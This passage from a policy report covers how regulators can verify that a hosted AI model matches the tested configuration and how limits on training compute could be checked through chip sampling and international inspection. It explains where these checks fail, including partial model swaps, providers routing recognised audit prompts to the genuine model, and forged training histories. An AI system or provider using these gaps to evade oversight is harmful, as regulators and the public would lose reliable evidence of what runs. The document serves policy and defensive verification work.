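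Evaluators with weak defences could also undermine a developer's security. A company that protects its weights against criminal gangs, roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, gains little if it sends a copy to a small charity with ordinary office computers. This risk is a good reason to use secure rooms and remote tools, but a weak reason to refuse access altogether. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be more likely than outside evaluators to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

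Evaluations take staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to deal with evaluators, and that the industry adopt standard terms so nobody has to negotiate from scratch. They also recommend accounts that expire automatically and records of everything an evaluator opens. These measures seem affordable for large companies, though a small developer might struggle with them.

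Developers are less likely to mention another reason for caution, which is that a thorough evaluation may show that a model performs badly or that the company ignored a risk, and the findings could end up in court. Casper and colleagues think that, without a legal requirement, these incentives will keep access shallow. They also warn that a shallow audit can do more harm than no audit if it persuades regulators that the model has been properly examined. A law could reduce this danger with little added work by requiring every published evaluation to state what access the evaluators had, how long they had it, and which tests the developer refused.

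Longer evaluations also create a technical problem because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. After 20 business days, the version the evaluators tested may differ considerably from the one the public receives.

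## Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested

Evaluators test one configuration of a model: its weights, the safeguards around them and the tools it can use. The provider of a hosted model can change any of these after approval while users still see the same model name. A rule that depends on testing therefore has to specify what the approval covers, and someone has to be able to check that the provider is still running the approved configuration.

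### What an approval has to specify

A product's name doesn't reliably identify the model that is running. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, differ only in their safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A regulator that tested Fable 5 and approved "the weights" would also be approving Mythos 5, which Anthropic withholds from the public. Approving "Fable 5" instead would cover a service in which a different model sometimes answers.

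Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after the export order, the underlying model was essentially the same but the layer of safeguards around it was new. A news list beside MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) dates the launch of Fable 5.2, the successor to 5.1, to 9 November. In five months, Anthropic changed the product at least once without renaming it and twice with a new version number. A regulator that had approved the June version would have needed rules for both kinds of change.

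A usable approval would list the weights and the precision at which the provider stores them, the classifiers, any second model that takes over some requests, the tools, and the system prompt (the standing instruction a provider places before every conversation). Tools belong on the list because a model that can run code can do more with the same weights.

Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to depart from such a list. They may quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, because the compressed model needs less hardware and usually answers almost as well. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider may also send requests to a different model when the advertised one is overloaded.

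Sometimes the model in use differs from the tested one by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some users writing in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also reports that some companies' hosted versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

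### Fixing the identity of a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes.

A developer can give a regulator a hash of the model's weights on the day of testing without revealing anything useful about the weights. If there is a dispute later, an inspector can hash the weights file on the provider's server and compare the two hashes.

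A matching hash proves only that the approved file is on the inspected server. The provider could keep it there and run a different model for customers on another machine. A hash also can't distinguish a trivial change from an important one, because saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash as thoroughly as retraining the model does. Regulators should therefore record separate hashes for the weights, the classifiers and the system prompt, so an inspector can at least tell which part has changed.

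### Asking the hardware what it is running

Attestation is a way to check that the computer answering queries has loaded the tested model file. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement identifying the software loaded in the sealed area.

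Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to build a system in which a developer and an auditor can work together without trusting each other:

1. The sealed area starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
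3. The software hashes the model, the test code and the test data, runs the tests and produces a single result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties those hashes to the result, and the software publishes it in a public log.
5. When the model goes into service, another sealed area loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each user gets an answer with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result.

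An agency with secret test questions could use the same arrangement to test a model whose weights the developer won't hand over.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, because the sealed areas that Schnabl and colleagues used did not support graphics processors. Their prices work out at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics processor without protection. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of ordinary processors without the sealed area, and adding the sealed area roughly doubles that price. They expected hardware that combines sealing with graphics processing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

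Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead on such hardware when they ran another small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 in its protected mode. The processor produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service works, and 15% fewer with a single request. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection to using the protected mode for small models. Large models need many processors working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected mode did not yet extend across several of them.

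With attestation, the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Researchers have broken into several of these sealed areas, for example by giving a processor false information about where its memory is. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But a flaw in any of that hardware could then leak the model or the tests.

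The signed statement covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so a filter on another server or an outside search tool can change without the statement changing. A provider could also send some customers to unprotected machines, and those customers would find out only if their software checks the signature on every answer. The hash in a statement is useful only if checkers know which hash to expect, so somebody has to publish a list of approved hashes.

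This design lets a developer have a compressed version of a model audited and then deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from it. In the prototype, the compressed model got 51.4% of the answers right on a general knowledge test and the full model got 58.9%, although part of the difference came from another setting. Regulators should be wary of this option, because versions that differ this much in general knowledge may also differ in what they refuse.

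### Comparing answers with a reference

Customers can test a service without its provider's help by comparing its answers with those of a reference model. They can't simply look for identical text, because a model normally picks each token partly at random and answers the same prompt differently each time. They have to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

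MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the reference model, and y and y′ are two from the service, all to the same prompt. The function k measures how similar two answers are, which Gao and colleagues do by counting the positions where both have the same token. E means the average over many pairs.

- E[k(x,x′)] is how much the reference model's answers resemble each other.
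- E[k(y,y′)] is how much the service's answers resemble each other.
- E[k(x,y)] is how much an answer from one resembles an answer from the other. The formula subtracts it twice to balance the first two terms.

Suppose that in 50-token answers, two answers from the reference model agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from each agree at 11. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4, which suggests that the two sources differ. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

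Real samples rarely give exactly zero, even when the models are identical. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the 1,000 splits give a value as large as the real one, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The tester decides in advance how rare a result must be to count as a difference, and this sets the false-alarm rate.

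The test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or watermarking, 77.4% of the time when it used ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a 1% false-alarm rate. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Fewer than one false alarm would be expected if all 31 had used those weights unaltered. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and the team disclosed his connection to the company.

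#### Why a difference may be innocent, and a pass may be worthless

A provider can defeat the test by using a different model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of an 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it caught compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. These results are much worse than those of Gao and colleagues, so a regulator should measure how often the test detects substitutions on the model in question before relying on it. A provider that recognizes the test prompts can also send only those to the genuine model.

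Simpler methods did even worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Models asked to identify themselves named their model family at best, and an instruction in the system prompt could change the answer.

Honest providers can also fail an audit, because they choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into each token), system prompt and software, often without publishing them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested how well an audit separates such choices from a real swap of models. The audit flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model reasons before answering,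 changed between lowest and highest. A regulator that didn't know the effort setting could easily accuse an honest company of swapping models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both difficulties. It tests for a service that uses another model for only a small share of its answers, and it allows for the range of settings an honest service might use. The auditor needs only text from the service, but must have the model's weights to run a copy, so an outsider can't use the method on Claude or GPT. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to check such closed models using the reasoning summaries shown to users.

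Customers of unofficial resellers probably need these tests most. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resellers' answers with those of the official services and found, for example, that the model one reseller sold as GPT-5 behaved measurably differently from the original. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

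### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

A much more precise test is possible if the provider cooperates. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers. A checker who has the weights, the settings and the seed should be able to reproduce the answer token by token.

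In practice the copies' outputs diverge, because computers round numbers and the order in which a processor adds them affects the rounding. That order depends on the type of processor and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests in which the outputs of reasoning models on different hardware set-ups diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens.

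One solution is to remove the variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to the same paper, this slows the main calculations by about 20% and still gives different results on different types of processor. *LLM-42* (2026) avoids some of that slowdown by enforcing exact repetition only for the jobs that need it, such as audits. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces a particular processor's rounding, so that an auditor can repeat the provider's calculation.

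Karvonen and colleagues accept the variation and measure it. The checker runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than generating a new answer, and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the checker compares the two tokens' total scores. If the checker's token scored 7.31, rounding probably explains the difference when the provider's token scored 7.30, but probably not when it scored 4.

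With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, this method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about a page of text. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, for example, took 1,000 to 5,000. On the largest model tested, which had 30 billion weights, the method sometimes missed the smallest changes when the provider and checker used different processors.

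A provider could cut the number of tokens to two by also sending a compressed record of the model's internal activity. To fake the record, it would have to run the full model, which removes the savings from cheating. But the record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, since a provider could write any text and then run the model over it.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

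A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a stated calculation without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value like a hash that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The regulator confirms that the commitment belongs to the model it tested. The provider can then prove that those weights produced any later output from a given prompt, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. The checker doesn't need to trust a chipmaker or hold a copy of the model.

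The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the same system on a model with 7 billion weights. Checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds.

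Newer systems are faster, but each has a drawback or proves something else. The alternative in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but it checks only the values along a path through the network, and its proof includes some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait by proving each layer of the model separately, but this requires many machines working at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles 512 tokens in 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and in 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but its proof is about training rather than answers to customers.

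The largest model in any of these measurements has 13 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times larger. A regulator could ask for proofs of a few answers from a small model, but a provider couldn't attach a proof to every answer from a large model.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file, or an inspector who can hash it on site | Minutes | Doesn't show which file answers customers |
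| Attestation | Protected hardware and a list of approved hashes | 3% to 15% less output for a small model on recent hardware | Depends on the chipmaker, and misses parts outside the sealed area |
| Comparing answers | A few hundred answers from the service and from a reference | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 | Misses partial swaps and confuses settings with swaps |
| Replay | Weights, settings and seeds | One pass through the model per answer | Needs access to the weights |
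| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and the provider's proof | Minutes per step for a model with 7 to 13 billion weights | Too slow for large models in daily use |

### A compressed model after approval

Suppose a regulator has approved a hosted model stored at 16 bits per weight and recorded its hash. Six months later, customers complain that the answers have got worse, and the regulator suspects that the provider is serving a 4-bit version to save money.

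If the provider already uses attestation on all its servers, the regulator can read the hash in the signed statements. The 4-bit file has a different hash, so comparing hashes carries no risk of a statistical false alarm. The regulator still has to confirm that ordinary customers' requests go to those servers, which it can do by opening an account under another name and checking the signatures on the answers it receives.

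Without attestation, the best method is replay. The regulator can download the reference copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, it can do the replay in a secure room at the provider's premises, on a copy whose hash matches the recorded hash. The provider has to supply the seeds, and it should generate one for every request by a fixed rule and keep it. If the regulator had to make a special request for a seed, the provider would know it was being audited and could answer with the approved model.

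The regulator collects 100 answers of at least 300 tokens through ordinary accounts and replays each one. Each replay has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an answer from the tested model, so an honest provider would get about one flag. If the regulator investigates only when there are five or more flags, it will investigate an honest provider about 0.3% of the time. A provider that used the 4-bit model for 20% of requests would get about 21 flags and almost certainly be caught, while one that used it for 5% would be caught about 70% of the time.

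These figures assume that the replay flags nearly every answer from the 4-bit model and that flags on honest answers are independent of each other. Karvonen and colleagues drew their 300 tokens from many answers, so the regulator should first check that the method works as well on single long ones. The independence assumption is more serious. If the provider has moved to a new type of processor that rounds differently, every honest answer may look slightly wrong, and repeating the test won't correct the error. The regulator should therefore include the provider's current hardware when it measures normal variation.

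A regulator with only an ordinary account has to test statistically whether the model's answers match those of the approved version, at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%. For a closed model, the regulator would compare them with answers it saved when it tested the approved version. This evidence is weak because the provider may have logged the regulator's prompts and can recognize them. It may justify an inspection, but not a fine.

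The regulator also needs to decide in advance whether compressing a model voids its approval. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original. If refusals held up equally well, a rule forbidding every such change would raise costs for little benefit. Karvonen and colleagues found that the difference between two standard programs running the same 30-billion-weight model was about as large as the difference made by deliberately compressing its working memory. The approval should therefore state how much difference is acceptable.

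### Which rules these checks support

These methods establish which model ran, but a dangerous model can pass all of them. For example, a perfect record of hashes would not have prevented the jailbreak of Fable 5. Similarly, a signed audit proves that a model got a certain score but does not establish what that score implies about safety.

The clearest use is to certify each version of a model. A certificate could list the hashes of the weights, classifiers and system prompt, the permitted tools, and the allowed ranges for settings such as precision and temperature. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would need separate certificates even though they share weights. For an open-weight model, the certificate would cover any hosting company that serves the listed configuration, and customers could check the configuration by replay. A company that fine-tunes the model would need a new certificate.

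Providers change their services too often to repeat every test each time, so a certificate needs rules for reporting changes. New weights could require new tests before release, while a new tool or a more compressed version could require a shorter set of tests. A provider that discovers a jailbreak should be able to tighten a filter immediately and report it afterwards, because waiting for approval would leave users exposed. The change should still be checked later, because a tighter filter can also block more harmless requests, as Fable 5's did. With attestation, an inspector can compare the dates in the provider's notices with those in the signed log. Without attestation, compliance depends largely on the provider's honesty, with occasional statistical tests as a deterrent.

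Customers also need notice of model changes. The National Law Review pointed out in June that some companies' systems adopt a provider's latest model automatically. A hospital that had tested one version could then end up using another without having decided to switch.

The same records help investigators after an incident. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator must prove in court that the model driving it at the time of an accident was the one that passed the audit. A signed statement could provide that proof. To find out why the model acted as it did, investigators would also need to run it again, so a law should require providers to keep retired versions for some years. Companies that build on a model need their own records, and The National Law Review advised them to note when they suspended access to Fable 5 and which model they used instead.

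Attribution is much harder once the weights are public. If police find a model file on a seized computer, a matching hash identifies the file beyond reasonable doubt. But a few minutes of fine-tuning gives the file a new hash, and the statistical tests are better at showing that two models differ than that one came from the other. Even with a perfect match, investigators still have to find out who was using the model.

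## Verifying limits on training and computing power

A hash or an attestation identifies an already trained model. A government that wants to limit training has to act earlier, before there is a model to test. It can still estimate how much computation the training will take, because the developer has to plan that computation and pay for the machines months in advance.

### Estimating the size of a training run

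Developers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion weights and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens:

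6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations is above the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold at which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. Its developer would have extra duties in Europe but not under the Californian law.

The same figure can be used to estimate how much hardware the run needs. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 694,000 chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 7,700 chips, along with a building, a power supply and cooling.

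Governments could try to track electricity or algorithms instead of AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered both in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up too little space for an inspector to find. They concluded that measuring the computation done by AI chips intrudes less on people who aren't developing AI.

A threshold can apply to the total number of operations, as in the EU and California, or to the combined speed of a group of chips, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. Speed is easier to verify because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they did. But a limit on speed only slows a training run, since the developer can use fewer chips for longer.

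People who want stricter rules still favor computing-power thresholds. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing for models above such a threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026). But Ansari found that regulators still have to rely on developers to report how much computing power they used.

### Checking chips at random

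In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify limits on AI training. Chips would keep records of their work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips.

1. At random moments, each chip pauses and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds into the developer's storage. The chip's built-in software records a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load false weights just beforehand.
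2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the model from various stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching weights and a transcript that shows how training led to them. The inspectors can then tell how large the run was and whether it followed the rules.

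Inspectors need to examine the chip in person, at the data centre or at a neutral site. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security, but doing so without leaving physical damage is hard.

Suppose the 7,700 chips in the example belong to a forbidden run, and inspectors check a random 0.1% of all chips. Each offending chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping, so the chance that the inspectors find at least one is:

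1 − 0.999⁷⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9995

The total number of chips hardly affects this result, but the inspectors would have to check more chips as the total grows, from 1,000 out of a million to 10,000 out of ten million.

To prove a violation, inspectors also need a chip that holds evidence of it. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the run passes it on about day 38. Copies made before then do not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped in time. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one copy every ten days. At that rate, 99.5% of the chips would make at least one copy in the remaining 52 days.

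Smaller runs are much harder to detect. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would occupy only about 100 of these chips for 90 days. The same check would find one of them less than 10% of the time. Spreading a large run over a longer period doesn't help the developer much. The run needs fewer chips at a time, but more inspections take place while it lasts, and Shavit estimates that the developer's chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5%.

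Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. There are probably more chips now than Shavit assumed, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. But even with several times as many inspectors, the agency would still be small.

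These calculations hold only if the directory lists every chip and the records are reliable. Shavit also had no good way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The scheme would then show only that no forbidden training run took place on the chips that their owners had agreed to have monitored.

### Testing the developer's account of its training

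A developer found with an incriminating hash might invent a harmless account of the training that produced it. Inspectors could check the account by repeating the whole training run, but this would take as much computing power as the original.

Verifiers can check a training run by repeating small parts of it. They take two consecutive copies of the model from the training transcript, train the earlier one on the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the later one. They can't expect an exact match because computers round numbers differently. This method, called proof of learning, began as a way for developers to prove that they owned a model, and researchers have since found ways to fake the proof.

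Forging a training history is a greater danger when the inspectors suspect the developer itself. A thief claiming somebody else's model has to invent a history from nothing, while a developer that broke the rules knows the real one and can alter it. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Inspectors can limit its options by requiring it to record a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will copy. This suits training on a fixed collection of text, but not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task and so produces much of the data during training.

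The inspectors could do this work without taking away the developer's secrets. Shavit suggests running the tests on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would bring in its data and weights, and the inspectors would run their tests and take out only the verdict. The inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for.

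Rules about training data are harder to verify than rules about size. Repeating a few segments of the training run can show that a developer mostly used the data it declared, but a small amount of forbidden data could be in a segment that nobody repeated. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a model's data, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it. A ban on a few files of pathogen genetics would be very difficult to verify this way.

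Nobody has found a verification method that provably resists forgery. Shavit left the problem open in 2023, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in 2025.

### Six layers for agreements between states

Inspectors from a rival state face a government that may help its companies cheat. They have to establish that the declared work in data centres matches the government's account and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in those data centres or in hidden ones. A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever the inspectors' checks are weakest.

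Baker and colleagues describe six sets of verification methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so one can fail without ruining the agreement.

| Layer | What it can catch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | False accounts of what each chip did, and unlicensed work if the chips refuse to do it | Many chips have some of these features, but a state could probably defeat them |
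| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Not built for this purpose; the best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs, with partial repeats of the declared work | Large amounts of undeclared work in known data centres | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Could start soon |
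| Interviews with staff | Violations that employees can't lie about convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites, without the other side's help | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Verification features built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips did, but they may be the hardest to make trustworthy. The same chip does the work and records it, and the inspecting state may not trust the chip's maker. Faulty security hardware often can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips might have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

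Outside sensors can be added to existing machines, but they have a margin of error. If a country has a million chips and its power meters can account for their work to within 5%, the work of 50,000 chips could go undetected. That is more than six times as many as the forbidden run in the example needs.

Staff are the most practical source of evidence of violations for now, because large models take many people to build. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A state could still pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a violation, so staff may become a less useful source of evidence just as an agreement becomes more urgent.

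The six layers come from a working paper that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews and has not been peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they thought of, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a test against a real intelligence agency. The layers also cover only the infrastructure around a model, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, so inspectors who know exactly how a model was trained may still not know whether it is safe.

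### Where chips are, and what they are allowed to do

The simplest way to keep a directory of chips accurate is to track them from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips, according to Shavit. Inspectors could count the output and make each holder responsible for any chips that disappear before reaching the next holder. Chips that companies bought before tracking began would need a separate search.

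A chip could also help to prove its location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer doesn't establish where the chip is, because networks add delays of their own. The method also relies on the chip's signing key staying secret, since anyone who had the key could answer from somewhere else.

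Checking a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. On 16 November 2026 the US government introduced a licence requirement for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The government wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Even a perfect location check wouldn't detect a Chinese customer renting one of those chips, because the chip would still be where its owner had declared it. Achieving the government's aim therefore also requires the data centres to identify their customers.

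Hardware can enforce limits as well as record violations. In one design, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which the issuer grants only if the chip's records show that its use followed the rules. Smuggled chips would soon become useless without anyone having to find them. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's data centres in a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown, or letting each country license its own chips while the other side watches.

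Little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues report that one leading approach received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips, and that hardware methods in general were expected to receive a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, reviews the technical feasibility of chip tracking, inspections and export controls for a possible agreement. It does not cover legal and political difficulties or consumer graphics cards.

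### Why thresholds weaken over time

As training methods improve, developers need less computation for the same ability. If the amount halves every year, then after two years a developer could match the model in the example with about 1,900 chips and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Checking 0.1% of all chips would then have about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the developer's. If chips also became twice as fast, the chance would fall to about 62%.

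Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary companies. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can permanently prevent models from gaining a given ability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, giving everyone else time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

An agreement could restrict research to slow the improvement of training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. Research is harder to watch than a large training run because a useful experiment may need few chips, and its result may be an idea that a scientist can remember.

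The formula 6ND also covers only part of the computation that goes into a modern system. Developers improve a model after its main training, for example with reinforcement learning, and California's law counts the computation for this towards its threshold. But a finished model can also give better answers if it reasons for longer, and limits on training don't cover the extra computation this takes.

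Computing power used to run models matters most when those models do AI research. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the 7,700 chips worked at a tenth of their training efficiency, they could run about 15,000 copies of the model in the example, each writing 50 tokens a second. Under a ban on new training alone, those copies could still design the next model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, accepts that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Until better tools exist, the treaty would require chips to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

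Developers can also spread training over many places. If the example run used 77 sites with 100 chips each, a rule that covered only large data centres would miss it, and satellite images would be little help in finding it. Random checks of individual chips would work just as well, because they don't depend on where the chips are. But these checks would fail if developers learned to train large models on thousands of consumer devices, which no proposed directory includes.

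Inspectors cannot use sampling to detect training runs small enough to complete on unlisted chips. With 1,000 of these chips, a country could complete the example run in just under two years, or in less than one if training became twice as efficient.

### What the calls for a slower pace would require

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Willison, who counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which does not yet exist. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

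Companies that would all like to slow down may keep racing because each expects the others to keep racing. This problem is known as a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Verification helps if it reveals that a company has broken an agreement early enough for its rivals to respond. Fortune (2026) reported that a slowdown would need a way to confirm that it was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

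Others soon made similar requests. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September asked the companies to negotiate a shared framework for their pace of development that third parties could verify. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published eight days later, called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments.

A slowdown among American companies would be much easier to check than one between rival states. The US government can demand documents, question staff under oath and punish those who lie. Embedded evaluators might also notice a large undeclared training run. Between states, how much inspectors could verify depends heavily on the commitment.

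| Commitment | Could another state check it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a declared group of chips | Yes, with inspectors or cameras on site | A way to know that there are no other chips |
| Build no very large new data centres | Mostly, from satellite images and site visits | A reliable way to find disguised or underground sites |
| Report every training run above a threshold | It could see that a report exists, but not whether the figure is right | Trustworthy records from the chips |
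| Train no model above a threshold | With limited confidence at declared sites, and hardly at all elsewhere | A complete directory of chips, and tested sensors or records |
| Don't use AI to automate AI research | No | A way to see what running models are doing without exposing users' data |
| Restrict research on better training methods | No | Almost everything except informants |

The companies want most to control the pace of automated research, which is among the hardest things in the table to verify. A limit on new training or new data centres would affect that pace only indirectly. The limit could still be worthwhile if it gave governments time to develop better verification methods, but it would not be good evidence that automated research had slowed.

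### The dialogue between the United States and China

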